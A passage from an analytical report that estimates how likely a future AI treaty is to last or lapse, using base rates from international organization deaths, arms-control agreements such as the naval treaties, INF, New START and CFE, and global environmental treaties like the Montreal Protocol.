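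In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 47 of 561 organizations, or 8.4%, died within ten years of their founding. The youngest dated from 2005 and she followed them all to 2015, so the data cover every organization's first ten years. The deaths include organizations that had successors. The rate may be slightly low, because she treated an inactive organization as dead only after ten years without activity. One that was founded in 2003 and stopped meeting in 2007 could still have counted as alive.

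A five-year rate has to be estimated from the annual risk. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, an organization had, on average, a 0.7% chance of dying without a successor in a given year. If that risk stayed constant, about 3.5% of organizations would die within five years and 7% within ten. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organizations are most vulnerable in their first three decades, so the five-year rate for new ones could be somewhat higher.

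These averages combine decades with very different death rates. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. The historical average also includes two world wars. A forecast for an AI treaty therefore depends heavily on how turbulent the next ten years will be.

### Technical bodies and security bodies

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also compared types of organization, using a statistical model that adjusts for features such as region and number of members. Technical and scientific bodies were the least likely of the specialized types to die. When only deaths without a successor are counted, the estimated hazard for a technical body was about half that for an economic one, while the hazard for a security body was about 1.8 times that for an economic one. The security estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval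 that runs from almost no difference to about three times the hazard. The difference is also no longer statistically significant if replacements and mergers count as deaths.

Her explanation is that a change in world politics can remove the reason for a security organization, while the need for common technical standards remains. When technical bodies do end, another organization often takes over their work. Of the 47 organizations that existed when the First World War began, the war and its aftermath ended 2 of the 19 technical bodies and both of the security ones. This fits the pattern, though two security organizations are too few to support much on their own.

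Military rivalry can deadlock an international body even when its work is technical. A European conference on the technical unification of railways, founded in 1882, worked on problems such as making rolling stock uniform so that trains could cross borders. Armies also moved by rail, and France and Germany struggled for control of the conference. It formally survived the First World War and gained members, but it was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. An international body that set standards for testing AI systems could face the same problem if governments came to see those standards as affecting military strength.

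The vulnerability of security organizations seems to conflict with Schmidt's finding that security treaties rarely lose a member through unilateral exit. Both could be true if security arrangements tend to end all at once. For example, the members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, dissolved it together in 1991. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts that as a death, but Schmidt classes it as cooperative rather than unilateral. A low rate of withdrawal from security treaties is therefore weaker evidence of durability than it first appears.

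### Whether withdrawals kill organizations

States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organizations between 1913 and 2022. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the departing state later rejoined in 40% of cases. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, partly because of the membership fee, and rejoined once its economy had improved. The Community kept growing in the meantime.

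Only 12 of the 130 organizations that died, or 9%, had lost a member beforehand, so a forecaster who watched only for withdrawals would have missed most of the deaths. About 16% of withdrawals were from organizations that later died. This share can be higher than 9% because many members can leave the same failing organization. For example, eight states left OCAM, an economic organization of African states and Madagascar, between 1965 and 1978, and it died in 1985.

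In an analysis that allowed for an organization's size, region and purpose, one state's departure made no detectable difference to the risk of death, but when about a third of the members left, the risk was roughly three times as high as when few or none did.

Most surprisingly, they found that when the leading state of a region withdrew, the organization's risk of death fell by about 100%. They suggest that such a departure can prompt reforms or leave behind members who agree more with each other. The United States left 11 organizations between 1815 and 2014, and none of them died. It later rejoined five, including UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency.

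The evidence for a protective effect is much weaker than that percentage suggests. The estimate rests on 39 cases in which an organization lost a regional power and did not die in the same year. An average organization has only a 0.7% chance of dying in any year, so we would expect about 0.3 deaths in 39 cases, and the chance of seeing none is 76%. We would therefore probably see no deaths even if a powerful state's departure had no effect. Two of the organizations died later. One was an association of countries that produce bauxite, the ore of aluminium. It lost Australia, the world's largest producer, in 1992 and died six years later.

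The association of bauxite producers may be a better guide to an AI treaty than UNESCO is. UNESCO could continue its work without the United States, but the bauxite association lost much of its purpose without the largest producer. A treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI would be in a similar position if the United States or China left.

### Agreements that exist but do little

An organization can also survive without accomplishing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray sorted international economic organizations into those that function, those that are dead, and "zombies", which continue without substantial activity or achievements. She found that organizations stay active more often when their secretariats can attract talented staff and make policy with some independence.

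Zombies are hard to count because some of them revive. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its rotating presidency, and became active again in 2012. Someone applying the ten-year rule in 2004 might have declared it dead. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considered measuring the vitality of every organization since 1815 but judged it nearly impossible, so she recorded only whether each was alive or dead. An unknown number of the 343 survivors in her data may therefore be zombies.

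The League of Nations shows how far an organization can decline before it dissolves. Membership peaked at 58 states, and Germany, Japan and Italy were among those that left before the Second World War. The League formally existed until April 1946, when it had 23 members. A dataset that records only when organizations dissolve would count the League as surviving until 1946, although it had failed at its central task years earlier.

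Treaty registers do not record whether governments comply, either. In Schmidt's data, only 2 of the 222 first exits broke the treaty's own rules on withdrawal, both by giving too little notice. Schmidt suspects that the register captures lawful exits much better than unlawful ones. Even a lawful notice can come years after a treaty has stopped mattering, so its date is a poor guide to when the treaty declined. Helfer recounts that in 2003 Australia's foreign ministry proposed leaving three labour conventions because applying them no longer served any purpose.

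### How 3.5% and 39% can both be right

Helfer's 3.5% refers to withdrawals by members, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39% refers to organizations that died. The figures are compatible because either outcome can happen without the other. The Southern African Development Community survived when the Seychelles left. The European Coal and Steel Community ended in 2002 because its founding treaty expired, without any member having to withdraw.

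The two counts also cover different lengths of time. The oldest treaties included in the 3.5% figure were about sixty years old when Helfer stopped counting, and many were much younger. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data go back two centuries and include both world wars. Counting only deaths within ten years of founding lowers her rate from 39% to 8.4%. Replacing Helfer's figure with a count of treaties known to have members raises the rate from 3.5% to 8.6%. The two adjusted rates are similar by coincidence, since the first measures deaths within ten years and the second measures first unilateral exits over periods of up to 65 years.

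The 8.4% is the more useful of the two for forecasting whether a new AI treaty will last, because it covers a fixed period and counts only cases where the whole arrangement ended. It fits best if the treaty would create a standing organization with no end date. Only 4 of the 561 organizations ended because their founding treaties expired, whereas three of the eight US–Russian nuclear treaties that entered into force expired. If an AI treaty had a fixed term, as those three did, the rate for organizations would probably understate its risk of ending.

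## How arms-control agreements have ended

The large counts measure how often states leave treaties and how often organizations cease to exist, but they show little about why. Arms-control agreements are few enough to examine individually. The causes matter to a forecast because a dispute that took thirty years to develop is weaker evidence that a new treaty will fail in its first decade than one that broke out in the third year.

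The table covers 19 agreements in five families. Years are counted from entry into force or, for two nuclear deals that were not treaties, from the day the governments concluded them. The exit of a main party counts as a lapse. An agreement can count as both renegotiated and lapsed, but as declined only if it had not lapsed. The counts are drawn from the history of each agreement, since no source publishes them.

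| Family | Agreements | Lapsed by year 5 | Lapsed by year 10 | Renegotiated by year 5 | Renegotiated by year 10 | Declined by year 5 | Declined by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CFE and Open Skies treaties in Europe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
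| Deals restraining one state's nuclear programme | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-universal bans | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 19 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Five of the 19 agreements (26%) lapsed within ten years. Without the four bans, none of which lapsed, the rate is 5 of 15, or 33%. Lapse rates range from none of four in one family of agreements to two of two in another, so the average depends heavily on how many agreements of each kind are included.

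### Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow

Of the eight nuclear treaties, only the SALT I Interim Agreement, a stopgap, lapsed within ten years. The ABM, INF and New START treaties lasted about 30, 31 and 15 years. Each time, the US government complained about countries that the treaty did not bind.

In 1974 the parties to the ABM Treaty agreed to tighten it, cutting the number of missile-defence sites each could have from two to one. In 1983 US satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. The treaty survived this, but ended later because President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. His administration also usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties, according to the Congressional Research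 Service.

A count of declines can miss violations that have not yet been discovered, as the Krasnoyarsk radar shows. The Soviet Union had probably begun building it before the ABM Treaty's tenth anniversary in 1982, but a record kept at the time would have shown no decline.

The INF Treaty had an even stronger first decade. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate for thirteen years (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). The dispute that ended the treaty became public only in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied it and replied that US missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire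 cruise missiles. When the Trump administration decided to leave, it also objected that China was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia.

Russia suspended New START in 2023 for a reason outside arms control. President Putin said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Putin later offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a new treaty that would include China.

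Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said a second extension would not have helped the United States even if it had been legal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that he considered a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate, given China's build-up. Russian officials have countered that any wider treaty should cover Britain and France.

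Washington and Moscow have agreed on little since. Just after the expiry, the Kremlin reported a shared understanding that talks should start soon, and the two militaries reopened a high-level channel closed since 2021. In August a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no limits on their own arsenals. China, which has more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make large cuts before it accepts any limit.

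China may have been a real reason for letting New START end or only a convenient argument, since Trump also called the treaty a "bad deal" and said Russia was grossly violating it. A treaty between the two leading powers becomes harder to defend at home as a third catches up. China took decades to become a serious nuclear competitor. If other countries could catch up in AI within a few years, an AI treaty between the United States and China would face the same pressure much sooner.

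### The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and stopped most construction of new battleships for ten years. It allowed the United States and Britain about five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. The treaty entered into force in August 1923. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the halt in construction to 1936 and added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. The table therefore lists the Washington treaty as renegotiated in its eighth year.

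Japanese nationalists resented the lower ratio. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi secured ratification of the London treaty over the objections of the naval staff. In November 1930, less than three weeks after the treaty took effect, an ultranationalist shot him, and he died of the wound the next year. Japan later demanded equality with the United States and Britain, which refused. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. Under that treaty's terms, one government's notice would end it for all five. The limits in both treaties expired on 31 December 1936, 13.4 years after the Washington treaty took effect and 6.2 years after the London treaty did.

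Japan walked out of the talks on a replacement naval treaty, but the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in 1936. It limited the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships, and took effect in July 1937. Within a year the three governments had raised the limit for a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000, because Japan would not say whether it was building larger ones. Britain suspended the treaty when war broke out in September 1939, and nobody revived it. Its formal term ran until the end of 1942, so counting expiry instead of abandonment would move its end from its third year in force to its sixth.

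The Washington treaty is good evidence that rivals can stop building their most prestigious weapons for more than a decade. It did not stop them competing in weapons it left uncapped, especially cruisers. The Second London treaty is closer to the situation Finke imagines for AI, in which a main rival has left a treaty and the remaining members limit only themselves. In the naval case, the remaining members responded by loosening the limits.

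### Conventional arms in Europe

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) lists the status of 29 agreements from 1919 to 2015, including the naval treaties and the INF Treaty. Ten are in force, sixteen are no longer valid, one has been replaced, one is suspended and one never took effect. The list does not include end dates, but the histories of many of the agreements are well known.

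At least three of the 28 agreements that took effect ended within five years of signature: the 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany, which Hitler renounced in 1939; the 1940 peace between Finland and the Soviet Union, which were at war again by June 1941; and the Second London treaty. At least two more, the first London treaty and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, ended within ten years. So at least 11% ended within five years and at least 18% within ten. Both figures are minimums, partly because Lippert treats all the peace treaties after each world war as one case, which leaves out any that ended early.

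Eight of the ten agreements still in force concern a particular place, such as the Svalbard archipelago, the Åland Islands or the buffer zone in Cyprus. Six agreements capped the forces of rival great powers. Five of these are no longer valid, and the sixth, the CFE Treaty, is suspended. A cap on AI training would resemble these six more than the agreements about particular places. However, the same slide towards war ended all four naval agreements, so the six failures are not independent. An agreement can also count as in force when a party has not fully complied with it. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia does, even though Russian troops never fully withdrew to their pre-war positions as it required.

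Lippert also classifies periods since 1919 by whether the great powers were optimistic about the world order. With the peace treaties counted separately, states signed 29 agreements in about 34 years of optimism and only 8 in about twice as many years of pessimism. If the classification is right, governments tend to sign agreements when relations are unusually good, and those agreements then have to survive when relations return to normal. However, hindsight may have influenced the classification, because historians know which periods produced agreements.

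#### The CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact on tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. States signed it in November 1990, and it entered into force in November 1992. By then the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved, so only one of the treaty's two blocs still existed. The treaty nevertheless led to the destruction of more than 50,000 weapons and vehicles.

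The treaty's first serious problem came in its third year, when Russia, then at war in Chechnya, missed a November 1995 deadline for meeting the limits on its northern and southern flanks. The parties responded by relaxing those limits in an agreement that took effect in 1997. The table records this as both a decline and a renegotiation. The episode could equally support a favorable view of the treaty, because its members dealt with a violation without losing the main limits.

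In 1999 the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an adapted version that replaced the limits for each bloc with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never took effect. Former Warsaw Pact members were joining NATO, and Russia objected that the original treaty no longer reflected the balance of forces. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007, fifteen years after it took effect. In 2011 the United States and most other NATO members stopped sending Russia data under the treaty. Russia's formal withdrawal took effect only in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty.

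Dating the end of the CFE Treaty to 2023 would therefore include sixteen years in which it did not restrain the state it was mainly meant to restrain. Using 2007 instead would not change a ten-year rate, because both dates fall after the treaty's tenth anniversary.

#### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. States signed it in March 1992, but it did not enter into force until January 2002. No member left during its first decade in force.

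The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get assurances that the remaining members would not pass data from their flights to Washington. The treaty has lapsed by the definition used here, because its two most important parties have left, but more than thirty states still belong and can fly over one another's territory.

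### Deals restraining one state's nuclear programme

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea lasted about eight years. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under international inspection. In return, the United States promised regular shipments of fuel oil and organized a consortium to build two nuclear power reactors that were harder to use for making weapons. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress. Fuel often arrived late and the reactors fell years behind schedule, but the freeze was still in place after five years.

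In October 2002 US officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea disputed this account. The consortium stopped the fuel shipments in November, and each side could say that the other had broken its promises first. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor, and it expelled the inspectors.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to break down in less than three years. Iran had accepted close inspection and limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the deal's main limits were temporary and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the enrichment limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in stages. Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve the deal but eventually used its procedure for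 restoring UN sanctions, which returned in September 2025.

The first breakdown date is the relevant one here because the exchange was mainly between Iran and the United States. A forecaster who treated the deal as intact until the sanctions returned would record no lapse within five years. The ten-year result would then depend on whether the count starts at the deal or at its implementation, because the sanctions returned 10.2 years after the first and 9.7 years after the second.

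Neither deal was a treaty. According to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), the Iran deal was made a political agreement so that it would not need US Senate approval. This made it easier for a later president to leave. But treaty status would not have been a strong barrier, since US presidents also left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties.

The form of the exchange may matter more. In both deals, one side gave up parts of a programme in return for fuel or sanctions relief that the other could stop quickly. American critics could also argue that the United States was rewarding an enemy. Two cases are too few to establish this explanation, but they suggest that the ten-year record of the US–Russian treaties is a poor guide to an AI agreement in which only one side limits itself.

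### Near-universal bans

The four bans in the table lost no members in their first ten years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the mine-ban convention in 1999 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2010.

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003, the treaty's thirty-third year, that it was ending the suspension and would be out the next day. Other governments argued that the three-month notice period had to start again, which would put the exit in April. The treaty's members have never formally agreed on North Korea's status, so anyone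 counting withdrawals has to decide whether to include this one and, if so, which date to use.

No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members had ten years to destroy their declared stockpiles, and neither the United States nor Russia met that deadline. Both received extensions, which the convention limited to five years, and missed the extended deadlines too. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but, according to international investigators, continued to use chemical weapons. A state can therefore remain a member while seriously violating the convention, although members have destroyed every stockpile they declared.

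#### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* describes this as the first withdrawal from a humanitarian arms-control treaty. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that five of the mine-ban convention's 166 parties then left. They made up 3% of the membership and left in the convention's twenty-seventh year.

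The sources differ on two of the dates. The dates below are from the UN notifications cited by ICDS, an Estonian think tank. Under the convention, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN.

| State | UN notification | Six months later | Date given by SIPRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 11 July 2025 | 11 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
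| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 10 January 2026 |

SIPRI appears to have swapped the dates for Finland and Poland. The remaining one-day difference could arise if the UN issued its notification the day after Finland submitted its notice. Neither discrepancy affects a rate measured in years, but a dataset that copied the swapped dates would give both countries the wrong date.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all cited the threat from Russia when they left the Ottawa Convention, and its exit rules gave them a reason to act early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. The five countries left while they could still do so lawfully. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion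 when it joined. ICDS considers this argument weak because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war, and the other members also rejected the suspension.

A clause that bars withdrawal during a crisis may therefore lead some members to withdraw before one begins. An AI treaty that barred exit during a declared emergency could give a nervous member the same reason to leave early.

The mine ban has survived, but Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their March 2008 deadlines for destroying stockpiles, which the table counts as a decline by year ten. China, Russia and the United States never joined, so it is unknown whether the convention could have kept them. Most members gave up a weapon they thought they were unlikely to need, and some left when they began to expect a land war. The bans with the best record are therefore weak evidence about an agreement that would restrict something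 its most powerful members value highly.

### What a database of 128 agreements adds

The most extensive collection of arms-control agreements comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. The Centre released the first version in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 it invited arms-control professionals and students to analyse the data over two days, and some published short articles about their findings.

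Wan and colleagues divided 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an outside body can check what states report. At the next two levels, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements, the largest group, have no oversight. For these agreements, a forecaster often has no missed report or halted inspection from which to date a decline, so a database can record no decline for decades after governments stopped complying.

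The team also counted new agreements with independent verification and found 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. The exact counts depend on how agreements are classified. The article describes verification by an independent body but includes the INF Treaty and New START, under which the parties inspected each other. Other coders might also have counted a treaty signed in 2006 to keep nuclear weapons out of Central Asia, which requires its five members to accept international inspections. One or two such cases would still not explain the drop from the 1990s.

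Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether the share of an agreement's signatories that had not ratified it was related to its number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether it had two parties or more. They found no statistically significant relationship. If anything, the share was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification, which is mild evidence against the worry that intrusive inspections put states off ratifying. However, governments that dislike inspections may never sign, and the study did not measure whether verification helps an agreement last.

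The same article shows that participation data can quickly go out of date. The database lists 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while the United Nations listed 25. The database also gives the Iran deal a ratification gap of 100%, although the deal never required ratification.

Some agreements fail between signature and entry into force. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) includes a 1925 convention on the arms trade that received sixteen ratifications, when it needed only fourteen, but never took effect because many governments had made their ratification conditional on ratification by others. The major AI powers could easily attach similar conditions to an AI treaty.

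The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* charts the cumulative number of treaty withdrawals. A cumulative total can never fall, so a rising line does not by itself show that withdrawals have become more common.

### Whether arms control is collapsing

Wan and colleagues call the recent period the "Great Expiry" and say verified arms control has been dying for thirty years. Nine of the 19 agreements in the five families have ended or lost a main party since 2000.

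| Agreement | What happened | Year | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | US withdrawal | 2002 | 29.7 |
| Agreed Framework | Collapse | 2002 | 8.1 |
| START I | Expiry | 2009 | 15.0 |
| SORT | Replacement by New START | 2011 | 7.7 |
| Iran deal | US exit | 2018 | 2.8 |
| INF Treaty | US withdrawal | 2019 | 31.2 |
| Open Skies Treaty | US withdrawal | 2020 | 18.9 |
| CFE Treaty | Russian withdrawal | 2023 | 31.0 |
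| New START | Expiry | 2026 | 15.0 |

Only three of the nine agreements had lasted less than ten years when they ended, and one of those had a successor. The other six had lasted at least fifteen years. The end dates cluster partly because a treaty from the early 1970s could not reach its thirtieth year until around 2000 or later.

Arms-control agreements that began after 2000 show no sign of lapsing sooner than earlier ones, though the samples are too small to reveal a moderate change in either direction. Of the fourteen that began earlier, four (29%) lapsed within ten years, compared with one of the five later ones (20%), the Iran deal. Leaving out the naval treaties, which ended as a world war approached, lowers the earlier rate to 2 of 11 (18%).

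The fall in new agreements is much clearer. Because almost nothing is replacing the old treaties, the number in force shrinks even if each one lasts as long as before. This is a reason to lower the forecast chance that major powers will sign an AI treaty. It is less clear whether forecasters should also expect a signed treaty to end sooner, because one signed in such unfavorable conditions might have unusually strong support.

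The same record can also be read in a more worrying way. When New START took effect in February 2011, six agreements in these families depended on a bargain between Moscow and either Washington or NATO. Four had ended by February 2026, assuming that the two treaties on nuclear explosions are still in force. If the risk of ending was constant, about 7% of the remaining agreements ended each year, and about 52% would end within ten years. If the count starts in January 2019 instead, the ten-year figure is about 79%.

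That calculation gives political conditions more weight than a treaty's age. The 79% is almost certainly too high as a general estimate, because choosing a start date just before a run of endings exaggerates the rate. Even the 52% comes from a few endings that share a cause, the breakdown in relations between Russia and the West. It would be a reasonable warning for a new treaty between those governments. For a treaty between the United States and China, the 26% to 33% from the first decades of past agreements seems a better starting point, adjusted upward if their relations look likely to deteriorate in the same way.

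## How environmental agreements have changed and lost members

Environmental treaties usually bind many states and depend less than arms control does on relations between two rivals, so they provide partly independent evidence about how long agreements last. Finke notes that restricting AI development could mean giving up short-term economic benefits, and people often object to environmental rules for the same reason.

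The fullest record is the International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database, which Ronald Mitchell started at the University of Oregon in 2002 and Université Laval in Quebec now hosts. *What we know (and could know) about international environmental agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020) reports that it covers more than 3,000 agreements. Most have only two parties. The IEA Database Project's *IEA Database Version Release Notes* list 2,108 two-party agreements in February 2017 and another 137 added a year later. The project suspects that its list of two-party agreements is less complete than its list of agreements with more parties.

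The 3,000 entries represent fewer than 3,000 separate bargains, because amendments and protocols (supplementary treaties) have their own entries. The database groups related entries into "lineages". In the IEA Database Project's example, the lineage on pollution from ships begins with a 1954 agreement on oil and continues with three amendments, a 1973 agreement that replaced the first, a 1978 protocol and numerous later amendments. Counting each entry as a treaty would count this one continuing effort many times.

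Changes to environmental agreements are common. Since 2010, states have concluded 17 new environmental agreements and amended seven each year, on average, according to *Treaty amendment procedures* (Belanger and Morin, 2024). *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) reports that 141 of 371 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 (38%) had gained a protocol or an amendment by the end of 2015. *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries* (Böhmelt, 2026) reports a lower share, almost 16% of 647 treaties.

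Much of the gap comes from protocols, which Böhmelt treats as separate treaties. Without protocols, the figure from Laurens and colleagues falls to 75 of 371, or 20%. Neither share is a five-year or ten-year rate, because in 2015 the oldest treaties were seventy years old and the newest were less than a year old.

### A general treaty first, binding limits later

Many environmental agreements begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets a general goal and creates a regular conference of its members. Governments add binding limits in later protocols, once they know more about the problem and about one another. For example, a 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe contained only a vague duty to reduce pollution but required a shared monitoring programme. According to Laurens and colleagues, computer models then provided a starting point for a 1985 protocol that required members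 to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30%.

A state can join a framework convention without accepting the limits set in its protocols, because each protocol requires separate ratification. The United States joined the 1992 UN climate convention but never ratified the convention's Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits. Nearly universal membership in a framework convention is therefore poor evidence that states will accept limits.

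States might take the same approach to AI, first signing a general treaty on sharing information about AI incidents and later negotiating a cap on computing power. If they never agreed on the cap, the first treaty could still last for decades, and a database would count it as still in force.

### Nine global treaties and their rates

The set below consists of environmental treaties that are open to all states, date from 1985 or later, have entered into force and mainly concern the atmosphere or hazardous substances. No source publishes rates for this set, so the rates here are calculated from the treaties' own dates. An amendment means any change to a treaty's text or annexes that alters what at least one party must do.

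| Treaty | Subject | Entered into force | First amendment adopted | Parties lost in first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Research and cooperation on the ozone layer | 22 Sept 1988 | None | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | 1 Jan 1989 | June 1990 | None |
| Basel Convention, 1989 | Trade in hazardous waste | 5 May 1992 | Sept 1995 | None |
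| UN climate convention, 1992 | General duties on climate change | 21 Mar 1994 | Dec 1997 | None |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Emission limits for industrialized countries | 16 Feb 2005 | Nov 2006 | Canada, 2012 |
| Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | Consent to imports of dangerous chemicals | 24 Feb 2004 | Sept 2004 | None |
| Stockholm Convention, 2001 | Long-lasting toxic chemicals | 17 May 2004 | May 2009 | None |
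| Minamata Convention, 2013 | Mercury | 16 Aug 2017 | Mar 2022 | Ten years not yet complete |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | National climate plans | 4 Nov 2016 | None | United States, 2020 and 2026 |

| Outcome, counted from entry into force | By year five | By year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed, if a treaty survives while other members remain bound | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Lapsed, if the exit of a main party is enough | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
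| Lost at least one party | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Parties adopted an amendment | 7 of 9 (78%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| An amendment entered into force | 3 of 9 (33%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The share of agreements with an adopted amendment appears to fall between years five and ten because the ten-year column leaves out the Minamata Convention, which will not be ten years old until August 2027. The share could not fall if both columns covered the same agreements. The Kaplan-Meier method gives 78% at both five and ten years.

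These rates are much higher than those for hundreds of environmental treaties. All nine treaties have a regular conference of members, and Laurens and colleagues found that treaties with such conferences change more often. Several also list chemicals, and their members expect to add to those lists. An AI treaty with a standing conference and a list of restricted activities would probably change about as often as these nine, but one without them might not change at all.

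An amendment can take many years to enter into force after members adopt it. In 1995 the members of the Basel Convention agreed to ban exports of hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries, but the ban took effect only in December 2019. An amendment to an AI treaty could be out of date long before the end of a 24-year wait.

The first row shows no lapses partly because governments wrote all nine treaties without end dates, so none could expire as New START did. By the method used earlier for the nuclear treaties, no lapses in eight cases is still compatible with a true ten-year lapse rate of up to 31%. The eight cases are also not fully independent, since Kyoto and Paris both belong to the climate convention.

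An arms-control agreement counted as lapsed if a main party left. Applying the same rule to the Paris Agreement means that 1 of 8 environmental treaties lapsed within ten years, compared with 5 of 19 arms-control agreements. If those six lapses had fallen at random among the 27 agreements, the environmental group would have had at most one of them about 41% of the time. The samples are therefore too small to show that environmental treaties last longer.

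### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrialized countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In June 1990, eighteen months after the protocol took effect, its members met in London and agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

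An unusual rule made this speed possible. A qualified majority of members can tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new schedule binds all members without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The London meeting also addressed the absence of China and India, which together had about 35% of the world's population. Both had refused to join because the protocol lacked provisions on money and technology for developing countries. The 1990 amendment created a fund for this purpose, and both countries joined within two years. Similarly, Laurens and colleagues found that the 371 treaties they studied were more likely to change when fewer of the original signatories had ratified. Low early ratification can therefore lead to a better treaty, so forecasters should be cautious about treating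 it as a sign of failure.

The early changes to the Montreal Protocol's deadlines made it stricter, as changes to environmental treaties usually do. Böhmelt reports that more than 90% of amendments in the data were probably meant to improve environmental conditions.

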